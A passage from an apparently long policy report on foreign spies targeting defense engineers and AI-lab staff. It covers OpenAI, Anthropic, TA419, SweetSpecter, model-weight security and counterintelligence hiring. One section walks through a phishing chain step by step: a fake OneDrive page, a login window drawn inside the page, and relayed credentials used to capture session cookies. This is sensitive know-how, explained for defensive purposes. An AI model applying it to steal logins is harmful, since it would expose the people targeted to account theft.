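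Companies can act without a new law. Long and Homovich, who work for Google, urge boards to ask whether their leaders use multi-factor authentication on all personal and professional platforms. The advice is reasonable, but it focuses on executives, and the Russian hackers also targeted engineers little known outside their field. A defense company should therefore consider what employees know, as well as their rank, when deciding whom to help.

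The main objection to monitoring employees' personal accounts is privacy. A private mailbox can reveal an employee's illness, debts, politics or search for another job. An employer who could read it might use the information when deciding on a promotion, and a government might use it when deciding on a security clearance. Employees who feared this might move sensitive conversations to accounts that nobody helped them protect.

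An employer can help protect engineers' personal accounts without reading their messages. It could give each engineer two security keys, explain how to set them up, and provide a phone number for anyone who receives a suspicious alert. The engineer would keep control of the account and never share a password. These steps would make a break-in less likely, though they would not let the company detect one.

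Employees can feel obliged to accept voluntary help from their employer, and a list of people who called for advice could be sensitive. An outside organization could run the advice service and tell the employer only how many people used it. Staff with security clearances would also need to know in advance which conversations the service might have to report, because promising complete confidentiality could conflict with the rules on reporting suspicious contacts.

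Offering security keys and setup help is easier to justify than monitoring private accounts, because it costs little and deals with a method Russian hackers have used against defense workers for years. The case for any particular program against false recruiters is weaker, because governments and platforms have published almost nothing on whether their efforts change what people do.

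## Approaches to AI researchers and policy experts

Hackers with suspected links to China have used similar methods on people who work in artificial intelligence. In May 2024, a group known as SweetSpecter emailed malware to OpenAI employees at their work and personal addresses. In 2026, another group, TA419, tried to steal the logins of American experts on AI policy. Only the OpenAI case clearly involved personal accounts, and there is no public evidence that either group stole anything from these targets.

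### A ChatGPT user with a problem

OpenAI learned about the emails from an outside tip. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) attributes the tip to "a credible source" whose security team had seen the group sending malicious attachments to the corporate and personal email accounts of some OpenAI employees. OpenAI does not name the source, but it may have been Proofpoint, a US email security company, which provided OpenAI's picture of one of the emails.

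The hackers posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help. They attached an archive called "some problems.zip", which contained a Windows shortcut. Anyone who opened the shortcut would have seen a document listing what looked like ChatGPT error messages, while malware called SugarGh0st started in the background. SugarGh0st lets hackers run commands on a computer, take screenshots and copy files. The fake recruiters of 2019 had used the same trick, with a list of salaries as the decoy.

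A company with millions of users gets complaints all the time, so the email gave employees little reason for suspicion. The hackers also did not need to know much about the recipient.

OpenAI's security team contacted the employees it thought the hackers had targeted and found that the company's existing controls had kept the emails out of their corporate inboxes. OpenAI's account ends with the broader claim that its security systems blocked the emails "before they reached employee inboxes". Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI said the attempt was unsuccessful.

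The broader claim probably also refers to work inboxes, because a company's mail filter does not cover an employee's private account. OpenAI does not separately explain what happened to the emails sent to private addresses. The email providers may have blocked them, or the employees may have ignored them. OpenAI could ask its employees, but it had no records of its own to check. An employee who opened the attachment at home might have noticed nothing wrong, because the document looked like an ordinary complaint.

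### Proofpoint's account of the emails

In May 2024, five months before OpenAI's public disclosure, Proofpoint described a campaign that used the same malware against fewer than ten people. Based on public information, all of them appeared to have a direct connection to one leading US AI organization. Proofpoint did not name the organization, but it was almost certainly OpenAI. Proofpoint called the group UNK_SweetSpecter, and the group posed in its email as a user having problems with an AI tool, according to Dark Reading's *US AI Experts Targeted in SugarGh0st RAT Campaign*.

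The hackers probably found their targets easily, since almost all the email addresses in the handful of SugarGh0st campaigns Proofpoint had seen appeared to be publicly available. The hackers wrote from a free email account. Proofpoint thanked Yahoo's security team for helping with the investigation. Yahoo runs a large free email service, so its help may explain how the investigators saw messages that never passed through a company's systems.

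The hackers said they wanted to be put in touch with "technical personnel". Proofpoint concluded that they were likely after non-public information about generative AI. On May 8, Reuters had reported that the US government was working on further limits to China's access to such technology, and Proofpoint suggested that restrictions might lead Chinese hackers to target the people who have it. But Proofpoint first saw most of the malware files that same day, so the news story itself probably did not prompt the campaign, though the hackers could have known about the policy debate for much longer.

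The evidence that the hackers speak Chinese is stronger than the evidence that they work for the Chinese government. SugarGh0st is a modified version of an older program. Chinese-speaking hackers typically use the older program, but others can also obtain it. Cisco Talos had found signs of Chinese in earlier attacks, and Proofpoint had no additional intelligence to strengthen the attribution. OpenAI calls the group a "suspected China-based adversary".

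While investigating the group's servers, OpenAI also found and banned ChatGPT accounts that were using them. The account holders had asked about software flaws, topics that would interest government employees, and attachment names that would not be blocked. They had also asked for variations on a job recruitment message. OpenAI does not say who was supposed to receive that message, but the request suggests that the group was also using or planning false job offers.

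### TA419 and the invented committee

TA419 targeted people who study AI policy. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) was the first public report on the group. According to Mascellino's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (2026), the group had been phishing staff at think tanks, defense contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025.

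In February 2026, the hackers emailed an AI policy analyst at a US think tank, posing as a senior employee of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The subject line was "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude", according to *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (Markovic, 2026). People were publicly debating the US military's use of Claude at the time, so an analyst would not have found the request strange.

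From July 8, the hackers posed as Lynne Parker, a former principal deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Later they posed as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. They invited targets to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to contribute to a Senate Foreign Relations Committee report on AI export controls and supply chains.

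The first emails contained no malicious links, so a mail filter had little to detect. Only people who replied got a link, which supposedly led to more information. It took them through several steps:

1. A site controlled by the hackers displayed a false loading screen for OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, and checked that the visitor was a person. This probably kept automatic security scanners away from the next page.
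2. A second site displayed what looked like a OneDrive folder of documents.
3. When the target clicked on a document, a Microsoft login form appeared in what looked like a new Chrome window. The hackers had drawn this window inside the page with a freely available tool.
4. The page relayed the login to Microsoft and was designed to capture the session cookies. The hackers' own script also accepted Microsoft's offer to keep the user signed in.

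A fake browser window can have a fake address bar, so the page might have fooled even someone who had learned to check the address. A passkey would not have worked on the page, and Proofpoint advised organizations to use passkeys or similar logins.

Markovic describes what the login page was built to capture but does not mention any stolen mailbox. Some of TA419's later emails also carried files infected with malware, according to Stan (2026) in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*.

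### Whom TA419 wrote to, and why

Stan reports that TA419 targeted fewer than ten people in the AI campaigns. Proofpoint declined to name them but said they included "experts working on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy". Reuters identified one as Alex Engler, a former White House official who heads a center on media, technology and democracy at the University of Pennsylvania. Engler confirmed receiving an email, according to the Reuters story, which ChinaTechNews carried as *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026).

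The campaign could do harm even with so few targets. If each of nine people had a 10 percent chance of giving up a login, the same rate as in the earlier example of 20 engineers, the chance of at least one theft would be about 61 percent.

Proofpoint thought the hackers were more interested in how the United States makes AI policy than in stealing technology. The choice of targets and the invented Senate report both fit this explanation. China has good reason to want information about this policymaking, because US export controls determine which advanced chips it can buy. Proofpoint also mentioned the dispute over distillation, which means training an AI model on the output of a stronger one. An expert's mailbox might also contain messages from researchers at AI companies, but there is no sign that TA419 was looking for those messages.

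The hackers were probably after work accounts. The login page was for Microsoft 365, which both organizations and individuals use, but Markovic notes that the page could get through conditional access checks. These are login rules set by an organization's administrators, for example about which devices staff may use, and private accounts do not normally have them. The case is therefore good evidence that spies approach AI policy experts by email, but weak evidence that they do so through private accounts.

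Proofpoint linked TA419 to China through the group's malware, servers and targets, which match the known priorities of Chinese intelligence. The company called the group "China-aligned" but did not publicly name an agency behind it. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Beijing has long denied hacking for espionage.

Another China-aligned group, TA415, had already used this method in July and August 2025, when it posed as the chair of the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in messages to specialists in US-China relations, trade and economic policy, according to The Hacker News (2025).

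The TA419 case shows that spies can use the names of people at AI companies without targeting those people. Proofpoint advised experts to treat unexpected messages about their field as a possible pretext and to check them through a separate channel. For example, an analyst who gets an email that appears to come from someone at Anthropic could call that person on a number found independently.

### How AI laboratories resemble defense contractors

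Like defense contractors, the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, often called AI laboratories, have information that foreign governments want and employees who are easy to find. An AI researcher may be easier to find than a missile engineer, because research papers name their authors and often give their email addresses. Many researchers also have personal websites that describe their current work.

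Recruiters contact AI researchers constantly, so a spy's unexpected offer of a job, a paid talk or an hour of consulting looks normal. Eric O'Neill, who used to catch spies for the FBI, told Fortune that an approach rarely starts with a request for company secrets. It may start at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app, according to Ma (2026) in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*. O'Neill was talking about executives, but the approach to the GE engineer also began innocently, with an invitation to give a lecture.

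The legal position of AI researchers is different. Most probably have no security clearance, although there are no good public figures. OpenAI required a US clearance in a recent advertisement for a senior security investigator, according to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article about hiring insider-threat specialists. That job may involve working with law enforcement, so the requirement is weak evidence about researchers.

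An uncleared researcher at a company with no classified contracts generally has no legal duty to report a suspicious contact. The company may require a report, but DCSA does not collect these reports. No one seems to count suspicious contacts at AI companies the way DCSA does for defense contractors. The small number of known approaches to AI researchers is therefore poor evidence that they are rare.

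Researchers who report a contact late risk less if they have no security clearance to lose, but they may still fear for their jobs. Huxiu reports that OpenAI fired three researchers after an investigation into leaks.

AI researchers also publish much more than weapons engineers do, and spies have no need to steal published methods. But the line between public and secret is harder to see in AI research, and elicitation works best when the other person is unsure where to stop. A weapons engineer can usually tell from a document's markings whether it is classified, while an AI researcher who is asked about training methods at a conference has to remember which details the company has published.

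Many researchers change employers. California, where several of the largest AI laboratories are based, generally does not let companies enforce agreements that stop former staff from joining a competitor. Trade secrets remain protected, but former employees still remember what they learned. Like the retired officers whom Chinese recruiters have approached, someone between jobs has no employer's security team to ask about a strange offer.

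### Model weights and research ideas

An AI laboratory wants to protect both its model weights and its research ideas. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored on the company's servers, and anyone who copies them can run the model without training it. Research ideas, such as a better way to train a model, are shared through messages, notes and conversations.

A spy is very unlikely to find an AI model's weights in a private mailbox. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up a terabyte, or a million megabytes. Gmail limits attachments to 25 megabytes, so sending the whole file would take 40,000 emails.

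An attacker could still start with a private account to reach the weights, as one did to get into Cisco's network in 2022. But once inside an AI laboratory's network, the attacker would also have to reach the systems that store the weights and get a very large file out unnoticed.

A useful research idea may fit in one sentence. Even learning that a rival tried and abandoned an expensive method could save a competitor months of work. Researchers might discuss such things in a private chat with a former colleague, or forward their notes to a personal account to read at home. No published study measures how often AI researchers do this, but defense workers did it under stricter rules.

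Ideas also end up on systems that the laboratory does not run. According to Huxiu, testers looking for flaws in an outside system used by Anthropic reached meeting notes and pay information within 12 hours, though the notes may or may not describe research.

### Are private accounts a likely route to AI secrets?

The argument that private accounts are a likely route to AI companies' secrets depends on several premises, including that spies have used such accounts to reach defense workers and that AI companies now have equally valuable secrets. The evidence supports some of these premises much better than others.

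| Premise | Evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign spies want AI companies' secrets | Proofpoint's assessment of the 2024 emails, and the companies' own warnings | Well, although the companies reveal few details |
| Spies write to AI researchers' private accounts | SweetSpecter's emails to OpenAI staff | By one documented campaign |
| Some researchers fall for the messages | No public case at an AI laboratory | Likely, judging by other industries, but unproven |
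| A private account holds secrets or leads to them | The Cisco break-in and the habits of defense workers | Plausible for ideas, and only indirectly for weights |
| Spies find this easier than other routes | Reports of weak company networks, and cases involving insiders | Poorly |

The last premise matters because spies are likely to use a route only if they prefer it to the alternatives. If they want model weights, they may do better to go through the company's own network.

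In 2024, the US research organization RAND published a framework with five levels of security for protecting model weights, giving companies and governments a common scale for judging how strong an attacker a laboratory could withstand. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below Level 3, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026).

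*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) explains that defenses at that level may stop criminals but not highly skilled government hackers. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at both companies, said they were "not even fully" at Level 3, which she considered far too low to protect against China. Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government hackers using advanced techniques.

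If Rosen is right, Chinese hackers might be able to reach the weights through the company's network without tricking a researcher at home. The largest known thefts of defense data also came through company networks.

This could change if the laboratories improve their security. Rosen said they would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can reach, although this could slow their research. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the government should require them to do more. Better network security would make the weights harder to steal, but it would also give spies more reason to approach the people who work with them. Lisenbee makes the same argument about the defense industry.

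Spies can also use people inside a company. In October 2026, the FBI announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive conference room. Leavy (2026) reports in *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* that the device was a $14 circuit board wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. According to Ma, the Justice Department alleged that the engineer had been communicating with a member of the Saudi royal family. No court has yet tested these accusations.

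In November 2026, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia lost the post after admitting to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China denied any espionage, and Nvidia's board did not think company secrets had been compromised. A relationship like this develops largely outside the corporate network, so an email filter or a security key would not help much against it.

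The argument that spies would target private accounts is therefore stronger for research ideas than for model weights. A researcher's private messages are a plausible place to look for unpublished ideas, and at least one group has sent malware to researchers' private accounts. There is no public evidence that anyone has obtained an AI secret this way, or that spies prefer it to hacking the company or recruiting an employee.

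### What the laboratories do about spies

AI laboratories have started hiring former intelligence agency employees. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence roles in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to figures Ma cites from the workforce data company Revelio Labs. OpenAI hired 22 in 2026, up from nine the year before. Huxiu gives the same figures but uses a Chinese word that can also mean job openings, so Revelio may have counted advertisements rather than people hired.

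Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security company, said there were not enough experienced people to fill them.

OpenAI's job advertisements also suggest that it has become more concerned. In early 2024, it wanted an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience. For its more recent senior post, it asked for at least eight years' experience and skill with tools that detect unusual staff behavior and sensitive data leaving the company. The job also includes vetting suppliers, hardware and software.

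*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes further measures that the Financial Times described in November 2026. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has run its corporate security since August 2025. The company uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, and has different access rules for private and public meeting rooms. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

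Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees. It told the Financial Times that it vets staff strictly, controls their access and monitors for insider risks. In 2025, it set up a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA.

Most of these measures protect buildings, company systems and hiring. They should help against an employee who copies files or plants a listening device, but they would do little to protect a researcher's private email account. An exception may be the threat-intelligence engineer Anthropic has been trying to hire. According to Huxiu, the engineer would track groups that target AI laboratories and analyze the phishing sites and malware those groups use. If the engineer found a fake login page before an attack, they could warn employees about it,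 even if the attackers planned to send the link to employees' private accounts.

Some security specialists want companies to look much further into employees' private lives. Huxiu mentions recommendations to examine their backgrounds, social media and finances, and even to give them lie detector tests. Such checks might reveal someone with large debts, whom a foreign service could try to recruit. But employees who expect their employer to hold private problems against them have a reason to hide an awkward contact, as Yeo's State Department recruit did.

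The cheaper measures available to defense contractors, such as security keys for employees' private accounts and a contact for questions about job offers, would also suit AI companies. Such a contact would probably be easier to introduce there, because fewer employees have to worry about how a report might affect their security clearance.

### Job applicants with false identities

Besides making false job offers, spies can apply for jobs at AI companies. In the filing for its stock-market listing, as quoted by Constantin, Anthropic wrote that "we have been and expect that we will continue to be targeted by" such applicants using false identities. A spy who is hired receives a work account and perhaps a company laptop, so they don't need to steal a password.

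The phrase "we have been" describes something that has already happened, so it carries more weight than a general warning. Companies list many possible dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves if investors later sue. The statement does not identify the applicants or give their number. Some may have worked for a government, while others may have wanted a well-paid job they could not have qualified for under their own names.

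Defense contractors may have the same problem, since résumé submissions are the most common kind of approach in DCSA's latest figures. But the agency counted suspicious applications of all kinds, and many applicants may have used their real names.

Checking documents helps. Anthropic's privacy notice for job applicants and staff lists passports, visas and driver's licenses among the information the company uses to verify identity. Such a check works best when the employer also confirms that the person who interviews matches the documents and is the one who later turns up for work. Remote hiring makes this harder, because one person can interview and another can do the job.

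An identity check would not catch a spy who applies under their real name. Dickson Yeo could have shown an employer his own passport. The check also would not help with someone a foreign service approaches after they are hired. Anthropic warned in the same filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its staff once they had joined. Researchers with relatives abroad could be especially vulnerable, as the GE engineer may have been.
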